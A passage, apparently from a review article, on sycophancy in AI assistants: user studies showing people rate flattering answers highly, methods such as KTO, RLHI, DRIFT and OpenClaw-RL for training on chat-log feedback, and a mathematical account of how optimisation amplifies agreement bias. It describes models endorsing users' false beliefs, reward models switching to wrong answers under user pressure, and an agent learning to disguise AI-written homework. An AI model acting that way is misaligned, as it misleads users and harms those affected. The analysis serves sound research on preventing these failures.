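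To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations overall. This held for all three kinds and across subjects.

When the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened, approval differed by the type of harm. It was well below average where Claude had distorted a user's actions or value judgements. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude had drafted and then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". Approval stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief, and most of these users still expressed that belief.

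These figures are weak evidence that people withdraw their approval once they discover the harm, though that may be true. The researchers identified distorted actions largely by looking for expressions of regret, and users who say they regret following Claude's advice will tend to press thumbs-down. Approval of false beliefs is more informative, because the definition of a false belief doesn't require the user to be pleased.

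Unlike the experiments, the ratings also don't include a comparison with a more candid answer to the same message, so we don't know how the same users would have rated one. Someone excited about a grand theory may be in a generous mood and might have given a gentle sceptic a thumbs-up too. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it. The data show that these risks didn't put off the users who left ratings, but they can't show that the risky answers caused the extra approval.

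Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the kind of reward model that companies use in training has this preference. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, for example by asking to be told what to do, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-N sampling with a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

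Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The standard model was therefore less biased than the thumbs data might suggest, but it did not correct the problem. The program that graded the answers sometimes classified near-identical advice differently, so the test could have missed a modest increase or decrease.

### Pleasure, ignorance, haste and deference

The most obvious explanation for these ratings is that people enjoy being told they are right. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one about half a standard deviation higher for understanding and care, and almost three quarters of a standard deviation higher for recognising their strengths. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. In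 the experiment where people chose between three assistants, those who picked the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Vanity can't easily explain everything, though. In Cheng and colleagues' imagined dilemmas, participants read about a stranger's behaviour and still rated the approving answer higher. They may have put themselves in the stranger's place, as instructed, or simply thought the approving answer was right.

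The second possibility is that users don't notice the error. The park visitor who reads that their intention was commendable doesn't learn why the park has no bins. In the live chats, the approving assistant suggested considering the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the disapproving one, so little alerted users that something was missing. In written comments, 7% of participants described the approving assistant as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving one. People who saw their adviser as more objective were also more strongly influenced by its approval. Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that left them with false beliefs, which fits this explanation well.

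Users also often rate an answer before they see its consequences. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a drafted message that later goes badly, the rating stays in the log unless the user returns to change it. Social media users face the same conflict between what they want in the moment and what they want on reflection.

But collecting ratings later may not be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned assistant every other day. Throughout the study, users of the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They also became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. It is hard for any individual to notice such a small decline,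 and harder to attribute it to a chatbot, so later ratings would probably miss it even though they would reflect a failed recipe or a disastrous text message.

Finally, some users may want someone else to decide. Sharma and colleagues mention a "robust human desire to defer" as a possible reason for the high ratings. In the conversations they flagged for value judgement distortion, nearly all users had asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?" Many of those who wanted a script accepted it with words like "perfect". A person who wants a decision made might be just as pleased with firm advice that goes against their wishes, which would not be sycophantic.

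Ibrahim and colleagues' results offer little support for this last explanation, at least as a reason for liking the sycophantic assistant. Over the three weeks, its users became more inclined to turn to AI for personal advice, relative to friends and family, than users of the neutral assistant did. This shift was statistically associated with feeling understood, but not with feeling more certain.

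The explanations probably overlap, and existing logs can't separate them, but an experiment could. A company might randomly give users either an agreeable or a candid answer, then ask them to rate it immediately and again a month later. It could also tell some users what the agreeable answer had left out. If this information lowered the answer's rating, ignorance would partly explain the original approval. If the rating fell after a month even without the information, haste would be part of the explanation too. A third group could get a firm answer that went against their wishes, and high ratings for it would suggest deference. If users still rated the agreeable answer highest after a month and after learning what it had left out, they would seem to want agreement and to know what they were getting.

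### The case for giving people what they like

If some users do want agreement, it isn't obvious that a company should withhold it. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to Science about Cheng and colleagues' paper, Meng (2026) accepts that training for satisfaction may bias models towards agreement. But Meng points out, in passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people treat each other in real life. Reducing sycophancy might also take away some of the empathy and ease of use that attract people to assistants.

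The objection about the human standard has some force, because a friend will often take your side in a quarrel and few people would call that a malfunction. Cheng and colleagues, replying to Meng, agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect neutrality from a machine. They got similar results when they used paid online raters instead of Reddit's readers.

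Support can also be what someone needs. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. They argue that in a crisis, immediate safety and support should come before encouraging independent judgement, which could do harm if it delayed help. About a quarter of the users who relied heavily on Claude seemed to have no working support from other people, so advising them to talk to a friend would not help much.

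In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and endorsement independently, and a warm tone had no significant effect on participants' belief that they were right or on their willingness to make amends. In principle, then, a developer can keep the warm tone and remove the unearned approval. Users may still feel less understood, though. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same instructions about tone, and people felt better understood by the one that agreed with them.

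The strongest part of the objection concerns paternalism. Adults are entitled to choose an agreeable companion over a candid one, just as they choose their friends. A company that overrides their ratings substitutes its own idea of what is good for them. Sharma and colleagues share some of this worry. They think that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself (patients often defer to doctors), but that an assistant risks disempowering users if it replaces their values with its own, even with good intentions. By that standard, an assistant that lectures its users about their duty to apologise could be as bad as one that flatters them.

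However, a thumbs-up is poor evidence that someone chose flattery, because they may have enjoyed it while believing it was an impartial opinion. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted when seeking advice, they attached much less importance to emotional support and validation from an AI system than from someone close to them. They considered practical advice and new perspectives about equally important from either source. Respecting what people say they want from an assistant might therefore mean giving less weight to their approval of its responses.

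The answer also affects other people, such as the partner or colleague who doesn't get an apology. That person can't rate the answer, and the user's right to choose comforting advice doesn't settle what they are owed. Training on approval also doesn't leave every user free to choose. If a company trains a single assistant on everyone's pooled ratings, the majority's preferences determine how it answers everyone else, including people like the 45% in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment who preferred an assistant that didn't automatically take their side.

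## Training methods that learn from chat logs

Researchers have published four main methods for training a model once its answers have been linked to users' reactions. Two of them, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) and a classifier that supplies the reward, need only a label of good or bad. The other two, RLHI and DRIFT, also use what the user wrote.

An invented exchange can show what each training method would teach. A user designing a calendar asks the assistant to confirm that 2100 will be a leap year. The assistant says it won't, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The user replies, "No, 2100 divides by 4, so it is one." The log now contains a user's correction of an answer that was right.

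### Predicting the reaction

The simplest recipe turns reactions into a reward model. The developer takes answers from the log, each with the conversation that led to it and a label y, which is 1 if the user reacted well and 0 otherwise. A classifier reads the conversation and the answer and returns a probability p of a good reaction. Training minimises

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest on average when p matches how often such answers get a good reaction. In reinforcement learning, p then serves as the reward or as one part of it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with heart reactions, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

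In the calendar exchange, the classifier's input contains a user's stated belief and an answer that contradicts it, and the label is 0. One such example has little effect, but thousands would train the classifier to assign a lower p to answers that contradict the user. Nothing in the input shows that the answer was correct.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, built a finer-grained version from users' replies in WildChat. An open OpenAI model sorted the replies into five levels of satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 examples on a scale from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model scores an answer as

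R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3),

which is the level it expects the user's reply to have. The calendar user's objection would count as an error correction, one step above the bottom.

Some of the sorting choices are debatable. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted requests for clarification as negative feedback, so the same message could count for a response under one method and against it under the other. On a hard test of choosing the correct answer despite distracting style and length, the larger version of the reward model still got 69.7% right, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to complain about answers that are long and wrong.

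Users' complaints about proper refusals did a lot of damage, though. A language model found and corrected about 572 labels based on these complaints, or 0.3% of the data. The smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal on 90.4% of sensitive prompts with the correction, but only 28.5% without it. The correction also overshot, lowering the share of harmless requests on which the model preferred the helpful answer from 97.0% to 72.0%.

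So a few hundred mistaken complaints of the same type can determine how a reward model scores a whole class of answers. A similar check on factual objections might keep the calendar answer from being penalized, but only if the checker applies the leap-year rule correctly regardless of how confident the user sounds.

### Learning from unpaired labels

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the labels. The usual method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Logs rarely contain such pairs, but KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only single answers marked good or bad.

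Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before training. For an answer y to a prompt x, define the shift

s(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The shift is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability, and positive if the answer has become more likely. KTO minimises the average of

λ_y − v(x, y),

where

v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β(s(x, y) − z₀)) for an answer labelled good,

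v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − s(x, y))) for an answer labelled bad.

The term z₀ is the KL divergence between π and π_ref, the average shift over the model's own answers. It acts as a reference point, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a baseline. A good answer reduces the loss only if its probability rises by more than this baseline. The S-shaped function σ makes each further gain count for less, and β sets how quickly that happens. A larger β also keeps the model closer to its starting point (β has the opposite effect in Shapira and colleagues' formula). The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples matter, and λ_y is whichever of the two applies.

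With both weights at 1, the calendar answer starts with a loss of 0.5, since s and z₀ are both zero. Because the answer is labelled bad, the loss falls as the model makes this correct answer less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO nearly ignores examples whose shift is far from the baseline, which can protect it from mislabelled data. If the rest of the data made polite corrections much more likely, this label would lose most of its effect. But if many users object to being corrected, their labels reinforce one another and the protection doesn't help.

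The weights matter because praise is rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the positive examples together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the negative ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 15 negative examples for every positive one, and at that ratio each positive example would count 15 to 22 times as much as a negative one. This rule would also amplify the praise that jailbreakers give for compliance.

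KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, it scored 53.5 on grade-school maths problems, against 40.0 for DPO. One KTO model did as well as its DPO counterpart after 90% of the good examples were removed from its training data. These experiments mostly used data made by splitting up existing preference pairs, and didn't use the reactions of people in the middle of a task.

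### Rewriting the poor answer

If the user has explained what was wrong, the developer can have a model fix the answer and train on the difference. *WildFeedback* (2024) did this with WildChat conversations by finding dissatisfied users, summarising what they wanted and generating better answers to pair with the originals. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, call their version Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). It works as follows:

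1. GPT-4o sorts each follow-up message into one of four types. About 27% of all user messages in WildChat are renewed attempts at the same task that contain feedback.
2. The assistant, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gets its earlier answer and the follow-up and writes a revision. Its instructions are to obey safety rules whatever the user suggests, and not to mention the feedback.
3. A conventional reward model scores both answers, taking into account a summary of the user's past preferences. The developer discards the pair if the revision scores lower.
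4. DPO trains the assistant to prefer the revision y⁺ to the original y⁻ by minimising −log σ(β[s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)]).

The prompt x in the last step ends before the complaint. In the calendar exchange, a model inclined to agree would write "Yes, 2100 will be a leap year" without mentioning the objection, and DPO would pair this answer with the user's original question. The assistant would therefore learn to confirm the false belief before the user has pushed back. The only safeguard is the reward model, which would have to score following the leap-year rule above agreeing with the user.

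Without that filter, RLHI improved on the original model by only 2.5 points on Jin and colleagues' main test, compared with about 20 points for the full method. They mention low-quality prompts and harmful feedback among the problems in the raw data.

RLHI has a second variant for logged requests that got no feedback. The assistant writes 64 answers to each request, the reward model ranks them using the summary of the user's preferences drawn from the log, and DPO trains the assistant on the best and worst. All the judgements of these answers come from the reward model.

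### Fresh answers against logged failures

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that dissatisfaction is more common and more informative than praise. In the WildFeedback data, GPT-4 had labelled about 12% of 88,920 conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. DRIFT keeps the dissatisfied conversations as examples of what to avoid and generates the better answers itself.

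Training starts with 491 pairs in which a user was dissatisfied with one answer and satisfied with its revision. In each later round, the latest model reads a conversation, including the complaint, and writes a revised answer. DPO then trains the model to prefer this answer to the logged one, without a reward model to check that it is better.

The correct calendar answer would be the rejected response in every round. What the model learns depends on how it responds to the complaint. If it gives in, DPO rewards the false confirmation. If it keeps its answer, both responses are correct and training mostly changes the style. A developer could reduce the risk by hiding the complaint from the model. When the researchers tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 51.0 on WildBench after two rounds, compared with 51.7 when it had read the complaints.

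### The measured gains

The table compares each starting model with the trained model and with a control method. For RLHI, the control rewrites answers without seeing the complaint. For DRIFT, the control is IterDPO, in which the current model writes both answers, one after reading the complaint and one before. The DRIFT and IterDPO figures are from the second round of training on all the conversations in which users were dissatisfied. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates adjusted for answer length.

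| Method and benchmark | Starting model | Control | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHI, WildChat UserEval | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| RLHI, AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| RLHI, Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| DRIFT 7B, WildBench | 48.7 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| DRIFT 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 39.7 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| DRIFT 14B, WildBench | 55.1 | 51.4 | 58.3 |
| DRIFT 14B, AlpacaEval 2 | 43.6 | 37.9 | 44.9 |

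RLHI's gains are large, but most don't depend on the complaints. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which use general prompts, the control scored within about a point of RLHI. The complaints helped more on UserEval, where OpenAI's o3 model judged answers to real users' later messages. Ten human judges preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons.

DRIFT's gains are smaller, and it isn't clear that dissatisfaction caused them. The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 30.0 on WildBench, far below the models that DRIFT trained. Training a model away from an older model's answers might help whether or not users had complained about them. The 14B model did slightly better (59.3) when trained on synthetic data scored by GPT-4, with no users involved. Repeating the training with randomly chosen logged answers would be a useful control.

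Training on only the 491 starting pairs brought the 7B model's AlpacaEval 2 score to 42.1 and the 14B model's to 45.8, so the later rounds added little to one and slightly lowered the other. The unadjusted win rates rose much more (from 36.7 to 45.3 for the 14B model), but the 14B model's WildBench answers also became 22% longer.

None of these benchmarks would reliably detect sycophancy. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench reward answers that a language model rates highly, and they don't systematically include users with false beliefs. UserEval could reward sycophancy, because its judge simulates how the user would rate the answer, and the calendar user would prefer a "yes". RLHI also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Such tests would reveal a model that had learned many falsehoods, but not one that gives up a correct answer under pressure.

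The training data for the reasoning result also leave out the difficult case, in which a user objects to a correct answer. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out mistakes in 10,000 maths solutions, all of them wrong. A suitable test would include objections to both right and wrong answers, since a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on objections to right answers alone.

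### Polarity and content

A negative label applies to a whole answer. If a user dislikes the last line of a long email, the label counts equally against the greeting, the facts and the spelling, and training has to average over many emails to find the fault. A complaint such as "the ending is too blunt" identifies the fault in one example. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of information evaluative and the second directive. Its evaluative signal is +1, 0 or −1, so it carries at most about 1.6 bits per answer, regardless of the answer's length.

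Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the content without any label or reward model. Their method shows the model the user's next message, o, and recalculates the probability of each word or word fragment (token) yᵢ in the original answer. The training signal for that token is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

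Training makes tokens with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If a user asks for a formal email and then complains about its tone, words like "Hey" get large negative values, while the rest of the email can stay as it was. An unrelated next message gives values close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

Suppose the model began its calendar answer with "No" at a probability of 0.9, and the user's objection lowers this to 0.3. The signal for that token is log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, so training makes "No" less likely. If the objection doesn't change the probability, the signal is zero. The method therefore takes any tendency the model already has to give in under pressure and trains it into the model's first answers.

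The content of a complaint probably carries more information than its polarity, but it isn't always more useful for training. IterDPO relies entirely on the complaint to make one answer better than the other, and it left both DRIFT models worse than they started. When the researchers hid the complaints from the 7B model, its IterDPO score on WildBench rose from 46.2 to 49.7. Some of the information in complaints is wrong, and complaints often concern one user's wishes, so a model that applies them to everyone's requests may get worse.

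### Data from the current model

Another problem with old logs is that they record reactions to a different model. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to imitate the answers in WildFeedback, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Choosing only answers that satisfied users doesn't solve this, because people who were satisfied with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 had little to compare it with. The DRIFT researchers tested SPIN, a method that always treats answers that satisfied users as the better ones, and it cut the 7B model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds.

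Even a model's own answers go out of date during training. Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 in two ways. When they collected all the answers beforehand, Llama's average over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When Llama wrote new answers throughout training, the average reached 62.6. The second method also chose from eight answers per prompt rather than four, so freshness may not explain the whole difference. It is still a plausible cause, because training on pairs of outdated answers can correct a fault the model no longer has and miss one it has just acquired.

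### Training on live conversations

This is a reason to train continuously on conversations with the latest model, and several methods from 2026 do so. Wang, Chen and colleagues built OpenClaw-RL for OpenClaw, an AI agent that works on the user's own computer. After each user reply or tool result, a judge model votes on whether the agent's last step was good. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint, and training moves the agent towards what it would have written with the hint in its prompt. The agent keeps serving users during training, which updates its weights after every 16 examples.

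The researchers tested this with three simulated users and counted the sessions until the agent met each user's preferences without being told. The agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions with both votes and hints, 14.1 with votes alone, and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints are more detailed than votes, but many replies don't contain one.

The simulated users also show how readily such a system adopts its users' aims. The agent learned to give a student homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, and to give a teacher comments with phrases like "well done!" If a judge accepted the calendar user's objection, it would supply a vote of −1 and a false hint that 2100 is a leap year.

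Kleine Buening and colleagues' method can also update a model as it interacts with users. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. The gains were modest on real WildChat logs, where the method can't learn as it goes. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 with conversations selected for feedback, and to 50.7 with random ones.

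*Sleep-Time Training* (2026) delays updates until the user is idle. It replays and repairs the steps an agent took during the day, then trains on the repaired versions before the next request. The improvements lasted across several cycles and carried over to new tasks. At the coding company Cursor, a cycle of collecting feedback from real users and retraining takes about five hours.

A model can also learn bad lessons quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback, and that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. The method also can't recognise an honest mistake, such as the calendar user's. The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback. An obvious one to try would be an instruction to check whether an objection is correct before learning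 from it.

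## How optimisation enlarges a small bias towards agreement

Training can make a model agree with users much more often even when the feedback favours agreement only slightly. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when this happens for sycophancy in the narrow sense. Their mathematics applies to any reward, whether it comes from paid annotators or from complaints in a chat log.

### Reweighting the base model

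As before, the agreement indicator A(x, y) is 1 if answer y endorses the belief in prompt x and 0 if it doesn't, and a model's sycophancy is its average A on prompts that signal a false belief.

In Shapira and colleagues' training objective, which balances reward against distance from the base model, a larger β means more optimisation pressure. (The "base model" here is the model as it stood before this stage, which has usually had some fine-tuning already.) If training finds the exact maximum, the trained model is

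π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore only changes how often the model gives each answer that the base model could already give. If one answer scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^β.

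The effect on agreement follows in two steps. Write E for an average over the base model's answers to one prompt. The trained model's average agreement is E[A e^(βr)] / Z, because each answer now carries the extra weight e^(βr) / Z. Subtracting the base model's average, E[A], and using Z = E[e^(βr)] gives

change in agreement = (E[A e^(βr)] − E[A] × E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

Because Z is always positive, agreement with the false belief rises exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward, meaning that answers endorsing the belief have larger weights, on average, than the others. Across a set of prompts, average agreement rises exactly when the average of this expression is positive. The same formula would describe the growth of hedging, flattery or any other measurable trait.

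Since A is either 0 or 1, the result also has a form that is easier to calculate with. Let p be the base model's probability of endorsing the belief, m₁ the average of e^(βr) over endorsing answers, and m₀ the average over the rest. Then

odds of endorsing after training = p / (1 − p) × m₁ / m₀.

### An example with complaints

Suppose the base model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%, so the base odds of endorsement are 0.25. Users complain about 30% of corrections and 10% of endorsements. The company sets the reward to the negative of the probability of a complaint, so a correction scores −0.3 and an endorsement −0.1. The ratio m₁ / m₀ is then e^(0.2β).

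| β | Odds multiplied by | Endorses the false belief | Draws a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 26% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 40% | 22% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% | 17% |
| 20 | 54.6 | 93% | 11% |

Most users in this example accept a correction without complaining, yet at β = 10 the model endorses the falsehood more than three times as often as before. Complaints fall by about a third, so a company that tracked only complaints would consider the training run a success.

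Whether 10 is a large value of β depends on the units of the reward, because only the product of β and the reward gap matters. If the company multiplied all its rewards by ten, β = 1 would have the same effect as β = 10 does now, so no value of β is safe for every reward.

The size of the change also depends on the base model's uncertainty. If the model had endorsed the belief in only 0.1% of its answers, β = 10 would have raised that to 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the base model nearly always gives the same response.

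### Average answers and rare ones

In the example every correction has the same score. Real answers vary, and which of them matter most depends on the pressure. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of endorsing answers − mean reward of the others).

Under weak optimisation pressure, comparing two averages is therefore enough. At β = 1, this approximation gives 23.2% endorsement in the complaint example, compared with the exact figure of 23.4%.

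Under strong optimisation, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can matter more than the average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example, but the reverse case is more worrying. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 99 in 100 endorsements score 0 and the hundredth, which might be an eloquent, well-organised defence of the user's mistake, scores 3. The mean reward for endorsing is only 0.03, so light training favours corrections, and endorsement falls from 20% to 10% at an optimisation strength of β = 1. But the rare endorsement has a weight of e^(3β), compared with e^β for a correction. Once β passes about 2.25, endorsement is more common than it was before training. At β = 3 the model endorses the falsehood in half of its answers, and nearly all of these endorsements are the kind that used to be rare. A developer who tested the lightly trained version would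 have concluded that training reduces sycophancy.

How bad this can get depends on how extreme the rare scores are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors in the reward have a heavy enough tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, even with a KL penalty. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty leads to real improvement. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed. A reward that is a probability, like the one in the complaint example, is bounded, which rules out their worst case but not the reversal at β = 2.25.

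Best-of-N sampling amplifies agreement in a similar way. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins a contest of N if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and so

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

This formula describes the procedure exactly, with no assumption about how well training works, and depends only on the ranking of the answers. In the complaint example every endorsement outscores every correction, so the user gets an endorsement unless all N candidates are corrections. The user therefore gets an endorsement 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with 16. These percentages would be the same if the scores differed by 0.002 instead of 0.2, whereas so small a gap would have little effect in training at β = 10. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so the share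 of endorsements rises more slowly as N grows.

### How raters' choices enter the reward

Most reward models learn from comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. Comparing two endorsements, or two corrections, says nothing directly about which type deserves more. The gap has to come from mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues summarise these with a single statistic:

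B = the average of log [P / (1 − P)] over mixed pairs,

where P is the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing answer. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another is the difference between their scores. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, B is therefore equal to the gap in mean reward, and a positive B means that weak training will increase sycophancy.

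If raters prefer the endorsement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, then B is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5^β. At β = 5, a model that endorsed 20% of the time before training would do so nearly two thirds of the time, which is more one-sided than the raters' 60% preference.

B can be negative even when endorsements win most comparisons, because rare but lopsided defeats count heavily. If nine endorsements in ten win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1%, endorsements win 54% overall, yet B is about −0.09. Optimisation can still increase endorsement in this case, because the nine ordinary endorsements outscore the corrections. If all corrections score the same, the odds of endorsement at β = 1 are already 35% higher than the base model's.

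The reward model does not have to be perfect either. Suppose the preference probabilities for mixed pairs, both the raters' and the reward model's, all lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average. The bound in the paper then implies that endorsements have the higher mean reward whenever B exceeds 0.22. A 60–40 preference gives a B well above that.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, and experiments on personal advice suggest that many people do. Shapira and colleagues add another possible reason, which is that some raters share the user's misconception and so prefer the answer that repeats it. They conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. User feedback nearly always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. If the conjecture is right, a company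 that replaces annotators with users increases B on questions where users are mistaken, even if users are better judges of practical results, such as whether their spreadsheet works.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from the tests that Sharma, Tong and colleagues built in 2023. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and others challenged a correct answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 128 answers, 64 under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The researchers scored the answers with three open reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

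The supportive answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. On most prompts, the correction scored higher on average, so optimisation should make a model more accurate there.

The researchers checked this prediction with best-of-N sampling from a different model that was not instructed to agree or disagree. A larger N produced more sycophantic answers where the measured reward gap favoured agreement, and fewer where it favoured correction. Because the effect of best-of-N selection follows from an exact formula, this result is mainly evidence that a gap measured on scripted answers also applies to answers a model writes on its own. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the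 version before it, but the two differ by a whole stage of training, so the comparison can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

As the researchers acknowledge, instructions to support the user probably made the scripted answers more encouraging and confident in style, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for that style. Some of the questions also have no false answer, such as one that asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

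*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the problem more directly, by counting how often a reward model that preferred the right answer to a question switched to a wrong one after the user suggested it. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the rate ranged from 22% to 55% across five reward models. The 8-billion-parameter version of a model based on Qwen switched less often than the 0.6-billion version on all four tests. The lowest rate on any of the tests was 12%, from another model.

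### The smallest penalty that prevents growth

A developer who knows that the reward favours agreement can subtract a penalty from it. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that stops sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. Among all models that endorse the false belief no more often than the base model, they wanted the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained model.

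The KL divergence between two models splits into two parts: how much they differ in the total probability of endorsing, and how much they differ in the proportions among endorsing answers and among correcting answers. The closest permitted model leaves those proportions alone, which makes the second part zero, and lowers the total only as far as the limit requires. That amounts to multiplying the weight of every endorsing answer by a single factor, e^(−βλ), which is the same as training on the reward

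r(x, y) − λ A(x, y)

for prompts that signal a false belief. The odds of endorsing become p / (1 − p) × e^(−βλ) × m₁ / m₀. Setting them equal to the base odds gives

λ = (1/β) log (m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀, since training then doesn't increase agreement in the first place.

In the complaint example, λ is 0.2 for every β. An endorsement then scores −0.3, the same as a correction, so the penalty stops sycophancy from growing but the model still endorses the falsehood 20% of the time. The model can also still learn other things from the feedback. If users complained less about brief, friendly corrections than about pompous ones, it would learn to write the friendly kind. With variable scores, the right penalty can depend on β. For the rare eloquent endorsement, it is zero at β = 1 and 0.47 at β = 3, so a developer who raised β would have to recalculate it.

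Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not suit new prompts. The paper therefore also derives a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps average sycophancy at the base level, but sycophancy can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

It is hard to know when to apply the penalty, because the developer must detect both that the answer agrees with the user and that the user's belief is false. Penalising agreement with true beliefs would train the model to contradict users who are right. Agreement can also be hard to detect, since an answer may endorse a view through what it leaves out. A model trained against a detector may also learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

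Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which trained a simple classifier to recognise signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and subtracted the classifier's output from the reward. This reduced sycophancy in several open models. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used a reward made up of separately weighted behaviours, so the weight on sycophancy was visible. It came out positive, even though the preferences came from a language model following Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which discourage sycophancy. This counts against Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that feedback based on explicit rules could avoid the biases of human raters. Making the weight negative left the trained model less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

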